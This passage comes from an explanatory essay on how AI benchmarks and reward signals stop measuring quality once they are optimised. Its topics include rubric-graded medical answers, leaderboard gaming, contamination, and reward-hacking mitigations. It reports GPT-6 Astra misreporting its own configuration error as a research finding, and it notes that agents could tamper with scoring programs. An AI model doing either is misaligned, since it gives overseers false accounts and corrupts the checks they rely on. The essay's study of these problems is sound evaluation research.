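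Mahmoud and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later tested how much this matters. On answers from an untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9 per cent of medical criteria. They then trained that model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At each stage, they took the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. That share rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked partway through and then lost a quarter of its gain, a rise and fall similar to the one Gao and colleagues measured. As with BLEURT, the judge's accuracy on ordinary output was a poor guide to its accuracy on output optimised to score well.

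GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit to answers that contained only one of two required points, implied a point without stating it, or merely touched on the right topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for high scores given for information or actions that an answer doesn't contain, and reports better results on medical tasks after adding explicit checks for them.

A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced these mistakes but didn't solve the problem. The share of rejected credits in medicine stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it judged overall quality without them. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

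Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this by mostly rewarding answers for what they include. Such criteria carried 90.2 per cent of the weight in the rubrics they analysed and 76.1 per cent in HealthBench. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than every way it could mislead someone.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to how the criteria are added up. In its experiments, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained and the results were measured in two ways. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, and appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that practising clinicians wrote, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

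| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped so that all in a group must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade for the list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions that cancel credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

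Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by more than five points but cut appropriateness by more than half. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria. Answers that were 42 per cent shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length was not the main cause. Changing how the criteria were combined helped more. Suppose the urgent instruction and danger signs in the invented example above form one group, and the three pieces of home-care advice form another. The short answer still scores 0.57, but the long one falls to 6/14, or 0.43.

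However, grouping the criteria recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation may also apply. A rubric can both omit important faults and combine its criteria badly.

This is a much clearer case than the exam stress tests of a measure becoming poor because it was a target, since the experiments compare the same model before and after optimisation. Optimisation does not always do this damage, however. When the same method trained models for creative and professional writing, judges who saw no rubric strongly preferred the trained version.

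The main limitation is that language models did the grading in both experiments. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used criteria written by clinicians, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro decided whether the answers met them. Two model judges that saw no rubric also preferred the original model's medical answers, one on about two thirds of questions and the other on nearly all. Their agreement makes it less likely that the result reflects a quirk of one grader, but doctors reading the same answers might judge the loss to be larger or smaller.

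### The dispute over exam benchmarks

Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues argued in *NEJM AI* in 2025 that exam benchmarks distract the field. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Raji says that the optimism these scores created is now leading people to use the models on real patients. The less a test resembles the setting where a hospital will use a model, the harder it is to predict how the model will fail. A review cited in the article found that only 5 per cent of evaluations of medical language models used real patient data, and very few tested tasks such as writing prescriptions or summarising conversations.

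Raji would start evaluation from the work clinicians do. Researchers could interview clinicians about how they work, collect the questions people ask during pilot projects, and recruit people to provoke failures. Hospitals could publish lists of the AI products they use. All this takes far longer than downloading MedQA, which is why the exam remains attractive.

Defenders of exam scores can reply that models with better scores tend to perform better elsewhere, and Bedi and colleagues' results give this some support. The scores on the original questions were too high, but they ranked the six models in nearly the same order as the altered questions did, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Gu and colleagues also found that newer models did modestly better under their stress tests. An exam may therefore separate weak models from strong ones even if a buyer can't use it to choose among the strong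 ones.

Exam scores and the appropriateness of answers can also move in opposite directions when a developer changes a single model. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training Qwen3-4B to imitate a set of example answers raised its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 66.3, while its MedQA score fell from 65.2 to 59.5. A developer who chose between the two versions by MedQA score would have kept the original, whose answers were less appropriate.

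Two randomised trials by Goh and colleagues give mixed support. Doctors worked on written cases based on real patients, with or without GPT-4. In the diagnosis trial, doctors scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. As in the Oxford trial, people using the model did much worse than the model alone. In the other trial, which tested decisions about treatment and further care, doctors scored 43.0 per cent with GPT-4 and 35.7 per cent without it. That is a real benefit, though both trials gave doctors tidier information than they would get in a clinic.

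Google has tested a chatbot on 98 real patients, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons agreed in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off than they would have been with a nurse or a questionnaire.

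## Public leaderboards and reused test sets

Few buyers can try a language model on real users before choosing one, so most look at a public leaderboard, which ranks systems by their scores on a shared test. A test that was sound when written can still give scores that are too high, in three main ways. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and a system would answer 70 per cent of any similar set correctly.

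*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. If a system has memorised the answers to 100 questions on a 1,000-question test and gets 70 per cent of the other 900 right, it scores 73 per cent.

*Selective submission* means entering several versions and publishing only the best result. If 20 versions are equally good, their scores still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the highest score averages about 72.7. This is the best-of-100 calculation, but with no real differences in quality between the versions.

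*Adaptive overfitting* happens when a developer repeatedly uses results from the same test to decide what to change. Suppose the developer tries 100 tweaks, and each changes the marks on ten questions, with each mark equally likely to go up or down. By luck, about 38 of the tweaks will raise the score, by just over three questions each. If the developer keeps all 38 and their effects add up, the score will rise about 12 points, from 70 to 82, but the system would still score 70 on new questions.

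The best evidence from real tests shows much less adaptive overfitting than is mathematically possible. In theory, it is the worst of the three because gains from luck accumulate.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

For most of a decade, researchers in image recognition compared their models on the same 50,000 photographs from a collection called ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test than on the original.

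The order of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, so the models with the highest scores lost slightly less than the others. This is evidence that the large drop did not come from overfitting, because if years of tuning had produced gains only on the old test, the highest-scoring models should have lost the most.

Harder images explain much of the fall. Recht and colleagues had asked annotators whether each image showed the object in its label. When they kept only images on which nearly all annotators agreed, accuracy rose slightly above its level on the original test. Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the main version of the new test was harder than the original even though the two matched on measured annotator agreement. Each image had only a few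 annotators, so the measurements were noisy and some images seemed easier than they were by chance. Correcting for this regression to the mean left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, shows contestants their scores on one part of the test data throughout a contest and uses a second part only once, to decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared scores on the two parts in more than 100 contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting, although many contestants had submitted repeatedly.

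The Kaggle result may not fully apply to AI leaderboards. Kaggle contestants know that a hidden test will decide the prize, so they have good reason not to optimize for the public score. A company launching a language model often benefits directly from a high public score, so it has more reason to optimize for it.

### Why a ranking can outlast the scores

A simple sum shows how the order can survive when the numbers do not:

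score = quality − difficulty + inflation

A test is about equally difficult for every system that takes it, so difficulty cancels when you subtract one system's score from another's. The remaining gap is the difference in quality plus the difference in how much tuning to the test has inflated each score. If all the competitors have tuned to the test about equally, the difference in inflation is small and the better system still scores higher.

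Similar models also tend to fail on the same items, which makes the gap between them more reliable than either score. Suppose two models score 75 and 76 per cent on 10,000 images. If their mistakes were unrelated, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, and a one-point lead would be weak evidence that one model is better. But if the models differ in correctness on only 5 per cent of the images, the standard error drops to about 0.22 points, and the lead is fairly secure.

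Neither argument applies when inflation is uneven, for instance because one developer has trained on the test and another hasn't. Language models learn from huge collections of web text, so this can happen unintentionally.

Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested for inflated scores with GSM1k, a set of about 1,000 new arithmetic problems modelled on GSM8K, a popular public test at primary-school level. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reports that some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to lose more, as would be expected if they had memorised those problems. These models are long out of date, but the results show that inflation differed between developers.

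Similarly, two models that tied on the original licensing questions got different scores on the altered versions that Bedi and colleagues used. A ranking that holds overall can therefore still be a poor guide to which of two models ranked next to each other is better.

Outsiders can seldom determine whether a particular score is contaminated. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers hid wrong options from multiple-choice questions and commercial models correctly guessed them, which the models could hardly have done without having seen the questions before. It also cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination. Landgrebe and Smith use this evidence to support their view that artificial general intelligence is impossible, but contamination only makes a score uninformative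 and doesn't show that a model lacks the ability being tested.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests programming ability on real problems that users reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A model writes a change to the code, called a patch, and succeeds if the patched code passes the project's own automated tests. OpenAI published a checked subset, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. It has 500 tasks from 12 projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Companies routinely quoted their scores on it when they released new models.

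OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. Its staff audited the 27.6 per cent of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of those had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. Landgrebe and Smith note that models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

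The flawed tests were there from the start, whereas contamination built up as models trained on public code. About 82 of the 138 audited tasks were flawed, or 16 per cent of the whole test. A programmer who solved every problem properly but failed all the flawed tests would score about 84 per cent, barely above the best model's score. Above 84 per cent the two faults interact, because one of the surest ways to gain marks is to remember the solution that the tests were written to accept.

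OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and harder tasks and draws on private commercial code. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it when it appeared, while comparable models scored above 70 per cent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith concede that some of this gap reflects the new test's greater difficulty. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 80.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*.

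Passing the tests is only a proxy for writing a patch that a project would want. METR, a group that measures what AI agents can do, asked maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to judge AI patches that had passed. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to criticism. An agent that can reach the scoring program may also raise its score by interfering with that program instead of doing the task, and no change to the questions will prevent this.

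### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which researchers at LMSYS started in 2023, has no fixed questions to memorise. A visitor types any question, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns these "battles" into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, scaled so that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(S_A − S_B)/400))

where S_A and S_B are the two models' scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the votes, and a lead of 10 points about 51 per cent.

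*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 2 million head-to-head comparisons between models on Chatbot Arena and found that some companies tested many unnamed versions of a model but published the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

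Arena, the organisation that now runs the site, replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed. By that account, the same rule applied to every developer, though some made more use of it than others. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address the main point, that a company could enter dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best.

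The two sides also disagree about how much private testing raises a score. The simulation by Singh and colleagues shows the best score rising with the number of versions tested, but they give the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that these numbers depend entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It also separates two effects that the simulation combines. Some versions score higher because they are better, which is what a benchmark is meant to detect, and others score higher by chance. When M identical versions receive n votes each, the best version's gain from chance grows only as √(log M / n).

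Arena estimates that choosing the best of 50 versions, each with 3,000 votes, raises the score by about 11 points through luck alone. This is plausible, since a score based on 3,000 votes against an equally strong opponent has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 such scores averages 2.25 standard errors above the mean, or about 14 points. An advantage of this size can change the order of closely ranked models, but it can't move a mediocre model to the top.

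Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a small model on the real Arena site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena answered that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but because people read the leaderboard by rank, a developer who can publish the better of two scores can benefit from that noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

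On Arena, a "better" model is one that voters prefer, and a developer with 27 versions can select for popularity itself. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its listed Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Unequal data and the revised rules

A developer that runs its own model for the Arena also receives the visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9 per cent. Arena objected that open models had received 40.9 per cent. Singh and colleagues' figure rises to 38.6 per cent, close to Arena's, if it includes the 29.7 per cent that went to models with public weights that are not fully open source.

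Old questions are useful because visitors repeat some of them; 7.3 per cent of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January. To see how much access to such data might help, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures. They tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena questions, for which GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

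| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. But a model could get better at answering open-ended questions in general without getting better at multiple choice. Open-ended questions from people who don't use the Arena would have been a fairer check. The Arena's operators object that ArenaHard uses a model as its judge, so it is a different test from the Arena.

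Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a privately tested model's score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. If a company gives Arena early access to one model and then releases a different one, Arena removes the score until it has tested the new model. Arena publishes a list of retired models. It also now shows the range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold, which makes it harder to mistake noise for a lead.

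The leaderboard did not adopt the two strictest proposals from Singh and colleagues: publishing every private score and capping the number of private versions, perhaps at three. Developers may still test several private versions and withdraw them. Fresh votes reduce the effect of luck on a version's score, but if the early votes stay in the total, 2,000 lucky votes averaged with 2,000 fresh ones leave half of that effect. Fresh votes also don't correct for a version that was chosen because it is unusually good at pleasing voters.

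### Length and formatting in human votes

Voters like long answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) estimated how much by adding style to the Bradley–Terry calculation:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γz

For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, then rescaled. Because of this division, 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) have a large effect on z when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, and almost none when they have 500 and 520. The calculation estimates the strengths and γ together, so votes that length alone would predict no longer raise a model's estimated strength.

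The coefficient (γ) for length was 0.249, while those for lists, headers and bold type were each 0.031 or less. A one-unit advantage in rescaled length raises a model's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50 to 56 per cent, equivalent to about 43 Arena points. This is several times the gain that Arena attributes to luck in 50 private tests.

Correcting for length and formatting moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS points out that an answer may be long because it explains its reasoning, in which case the correction takes away credit the model earned. The data come from ordinary votes, so they can't show whether voters favored the length itself or the reasoning. An experiment that varied length at random could separate the two effects.

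The correction also covers only the features on its list. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended it to emojis and emotional tone after newer models had become more expressive. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that models can exploit such preferences to rank higher on the Arena. A rival leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load. Each correction removes one easy way to gain rank, but developers still have a reason to look for others. Since July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has also offered rankings by reward models trained on its votes. These models could reproduce the voters' tastes and add new errors.

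### Work graded by hand

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work, and people graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

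Work that scores 65 per cent meets 65 per cent of the items on a grading list, but it is still a failure. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

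The gap has more ordinary explanations, such as chance, than OpenAI tuning its model to the benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had only 11 tasks. If the November round was about as small, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average gap would have a standard error of about 9 points.

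A single index also hides what each model is good at. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows this with an earlier pair of models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by only two points on the index but by 21 on SWE-bench Pro, while GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead in mathematics. Two models can therefore have similar overall scores but differ widely on particular kinds of work, even without human graders or overfitting.

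Results also depend on which tasks are chosen. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. Epoch's tasks reflect one research group's work, including its taste in charts. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Dropping solved tasks keeps the average score lower than it would otherwise be.

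The October round is some evidence against tuning as a simple explanation for the later gap. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65 per cent by hand, which agreed with their near-tie on the index. Tuning could explain that gap only if it had inflated OpenAI's scores much more than Anthropic's in the weeks between.

### One correct answer and consistent accuracy

Most leaderboards give a model one try at each question, so their scores don't show whether it would be right every time. Suppose a model answers 97 per cent of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try, and an evaluator then credits only the questions it gets right five times in a row.

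If the model has an independent 3 per cent chance of a slip on each attempt, its score falls to 86 per cent when all five attempts must be correct (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86), even if it has memorised nothing. If it always makes mistakes on the same few questions, the score stays at 97 per cent. The single-try score is the relevant one for someone who wants one answer and will check it, while the stricter score is a better guide to how an agent will do when it has to get a long series of easy steps right.

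If the evaluator rewords the question between tries, the score could also drop because the model has memorised the original wording and fails on the variant. Repeating the original wording as well would help to distinguish memorisation from random slips, since slips would lower the score on both versions and memorisation only on the reworded one.

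## Separating the evaluation measure from the training target

Rewording a question can reveal that a model has memorised it, but by then the score on the original wording is already inflated. Evaluators can also try to prevent developers from optimising for the measure. Most methods for doing this withhold information that honest developers would have used.

### Releasing fewer scores

A developer who tries 100 small tweaks and keeps the 38 that happen to help has to see the score after each one. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that usually doesn't show it. It displays error rates, so lower is better, and the organiser chooses a step size η. For each submission, the leaderboard does the following:

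1. It measures the submission's error rate on the hidden test labels.
2. If that rate is below the displayed figure by more than η, it rounds the new rate to the nearest multiple of η and displays it.
3. Otherwise, it displays the old figure again.

The first submission always gets a score. With a step of one percentage point, a short run might go like this:

| Submission | Error rate on the test | Displayed |
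|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.3% | 30% |
| 2 | 29.6% | 30% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 30% |
| 4 | 28.4% | 28% |
| 5 | 27.3% | 28% |
| 6 | 31.0% | 28% |
| 7 | 26.7% | 27% |

The developer never learns that submission 3 beat submission 2, or that submission 6 was a step backwards. In the earlier example of 100 tweaks, each affecting ten of 1,000 questions, suppose the error rate starts at exactly 30 per cent. No single tweak can lower it by more than one point, so the Ladder displays 30 per cent every time, and the developer can't tell the 38 lucky tweaks from the others. The drawback is that the method would also hide a real improvement of half a point.

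Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard's error as the largest gap, at any time in the contest, between the displayed figure and the true error rate of the best submission so far. With k submissions, n test items and a well-chosen step, this gap is very likely to be at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

On a leaderboard that reports every score, the worst-case error grows with the square root of k. The Ladder has a smaller worst-case error because the displayed figure can fall only about 1/η times, which limits what a developer can learn from any number of submissions. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can reduce the worst-case error below the order of (log k / n)^(1/2).

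The guarantee is loose. For a test of 50,000 items and a four-point step, the theorem gives a 95 per cent probability that the displayed figure is within about 9.6 points of the true one after 1,000 submissions. But the margin rises to only 11.1 points after a million submissions.

In a deliberate attack, scores on a Kaggle-style leaderboard soon became badly inflated, while the Ladder's showed only a small bias. Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle contest with the Ladder and got a leaderboard that did not differ significantly from Kaggle's. Contestants had overfitted little in that contest, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does no great harm, but it does not show that the Ladder was needed.

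An entrant with many accounts can evade the limit. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test must grow in proportion to the number of accounts, so if an entrant has 20 accounts, the organiser needs about 20 times as many test items for the same guarantee. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which works however many accounts an entrant has.

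The *reusable holdout* lets developers run more general queries on the hidden data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes an algorithm called Thresholdout that compares each result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which the developer could have worked out anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with some random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Suppose the threshold is about four points. For a model with 80 per cent accuracy on the training data and 79 on the held-out data, the algorithm returns 80 and leaves the budget unchanged. For a model with 92 on the training data and 81 on the held-out data, it returns a figure near 81 and deducts one unit. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

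Both methods prevent adaptive overfitting, which turned out to be small on ImageNet and Kaggle, but they do nothing about contamination. A model that has memorised the answers has a much lower error rate on the test, so the Ladder reports it.

### Private and refreshed tests

Keeping the questions private makes memorisation harder, and replacing them regularly limits the damage when they leak. LiveCodeBench, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so evaluators can limit a test to problems newer than the model's training data. One DeepSeek model did much worse on problems published after August 2023 than on older ones, as you would expect if it had trained on the older ones. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) similarly compares how well 19 language models predict text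 newer than any of their training data.

Test questions are rarely completely private. To test a company's model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the company's servers and rely on its promise not to use them. A company can also get access by funding the test. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and Epoch was preparing 50 further problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. These measures may have been enough to keep the scores valid, but other companies had no such access, and outsiders could not check how OpenAI used it.

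Secrecy also hides mistakes in the test. OpenAI's staff could find the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them. If a private benchmark rejected correct answers at the same rate, developers would see only a low score and have no way to contest it. An evaluator can reduce this problem by letting an independent reviewer inspect the questions and publishing each set after retiring it.

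Refreshing a test makes scores from different years hard to compare. Suppose an old model scores 70 on the 2025 version and 62 on the 2026 version, and a new model scores 68 on the 2026 version. If the 2026 version is eight points harder, the new model would have scored 76 on the 2025 version. But if the old model gained five points on the 2025 version from memorised answers, the 2026 version is only three points harder, and the new model would have scored 71. In both cases, the new model beats the old one by six points on the 2026 version. But if a third model took only the 2025 version and can no longer be run, the new model's lead over it remains uncertain.

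### Choosing measures late or at random

A developer can also have less reason to optimise for a test if nobody knows exactly how it will count. Manheim discusses several such designs, drawing more on examples from schools, business and regulation than on experiments.

One safeguard is to use several measures. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and physical education don't affect it, so even a crude measure of the missing subjects may help. Different measures also tend to require different behaviour, which makes them harder to manipulate together. But when a score is complicated, people have less idea what to work on, and its designers may find it harder to see how someone could exploit it.

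Secrecy works best if the evaluator uses a measure once and then changes it, as examiners do when they write a new exam each year. If the evaluator keeps reusing a measure, people infer it from who gets rewarded. The managers who run the system may also leak it, particularly if their own performance is judged on the results.

An evaluator can instead choose part of the measure after all the results are in, for example by setting the weights then and giving less weight to a component that somebody has exploited. This can lead to favouritism, or at least the suspicion of it. Manheim therefore suggests leaving the choice to someone with no direct involvement and being open about how they make it. Choosing late also gives developers less useful feedback while they are working.

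Choosing the test by random draw removes discretion over which test counts. Suppose an evaluator has four tests, and a developer has time either to inflate one score by eight points or to improve the system enough to gain three points on every test. If the developer knows which test counts, inflating that score gains eight points and real improvement gains three. If the evaluator draws the test after entries close, inflating one score gains only two points on average, while real improvement still gains three. But the draw adds luck to the result, and an entrant who loses because of it may fairly complain.

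WMT's organisers averaged several measures for their automatic ranking in 2025, but some entrants had already optimised for those measures, and the organisers dropped that ranking in 2026. Choosing a measure at random would not have helped much either, because a trick that raises the score on every measure works whichever one the evaluator picks.

### Metrics that make the same mistakes

Averaging metrics reduces errors only to the extent that the errors differ. Suppose two metrics each equal quality plus an error, as in the best-of-100 example, with quality and both errors having a standard deviation of 1. If ρ is the correlation between the errors, the variance of the error in the average is

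(1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging two metrics halves the error variance if their errors are independent, but only lowers it from 1 to 0.9 if the errors have a correlation ρ of 0.8. For m metrics with the same correlation between every pair, the variance is ρ + (1 − ρ)/m, which never falls below ρ. The table shows the results when a developer picks the best of 100 versions by the average.

| Metrics averaged | Correlation between errors | Share of the winner's score that is real | Winner's expected quality |
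|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 50% | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0 | 67% | 2.05 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 53% | 1.82 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 55% | 1.86 |

Two metrics with independent errors beat ten with similar ones.

Two metrics' errors may be more correlated on outputs found by optimising for high scores than on ordinary outputs. For example, if both metrics over-reward long answers, and ordinary answers are all about the same length, their errors will look nearly independent until somebody trains a system on their average score.

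When Kocmi and colleagues published WMT's 2025 preliminary ranking, they warned that the scores of learned metrics often correlate highly with one another. Yet they kept their two language-model judges for languages that the judges might not officially support, partly because the judges agreed with each other and with the other metrics. Such agreement is good evidence only if the metrics have different weaknesses, since metrics that all ignore dialect will agree on a translation even when it is in the wrong dialect.

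### Limiting how hard a system optimises

Manheim also suggests rewarding people for reaching a standard rather than for maximising their score, so that they have no reason to raise the score further once they reach it. Developers do something similar in training when they make high rewards harder to exploit, penalise large changes, or stop training early.

A *reward ensemble* scores each answer with several reward models. Taking the lowest score is more cautious than taking the average. Suppose three models give a plain answer 6, 6 and 6, and a padded one 9, 8 and 3. The padded answer has the higher average but the lower minimum. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) tested such rules with a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had. With best-of-n sampling, the cautious rules practically eliminated the decline in quality. With reinforcement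 learning, they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it with no loss of performance.

The third model in the invented example helps only because it doesn't make the same mistake as the others. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the last stage of training. Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because in some cases all the members made similar mistakes. Separate pretraining is also expensive, and every model has to score every answer.

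The usual KL penalty can miss the rare, very high rewards that Kwa and colleagues described. Take an answer that the original model gives once in a million times, and suppose training raises this to once in a thousand. If its reward is 10,000, average reward rises by about 10, while the KL divergence rises by only 0.006. *Correlated Proxies* instead recommends a penalty on the χ² divergence, the sum of

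(new probability − old probability)² / old probability

For the same change, this is about 1, roughly 170 times as much. The penalty also guarantees that the true reward improves if the proxy improves by enough, provided that the two correlate under the original model. A developer still has to know how strongly they correlate to set the penalty.

Karwowski and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop training. They treat the proxy and the true reward as two directions with an angle between them. At first, training can move in the direction of the proxy, which usually raises the true reward too. Then training reaches a limit, because an agent that spends more time on one action has less for others. To raise the proxy further, training has to turn along that limit, and after the turn the true reward may fall.

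If the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, no step within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction can lower the true reward. With θ at 30°, a developer could continue while each step stays within 60° and stop before the first step that doesn't. This prevents the true reward from falling, but because the rule guards against the worst case, a developer whose proxy is wrong in a harmless direction gives up gains unnecessarily. The experiments used small simulated environments. Nobody knows the angle for a large language model, and estimating it requires independent evidence about the true reward.

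### A cap on perplexity

All these safeguards assume that developers want good scores, but a developer might want bad ones under a proposal that OpenAI's leaders made in November 2026. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

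Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a way to measure the steps. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(each token, given the tokens before it)

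perplexity = exp(loss)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and better predictions lower it. *Pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training on text, consists of reducing the loss from which perplexity is calculated.

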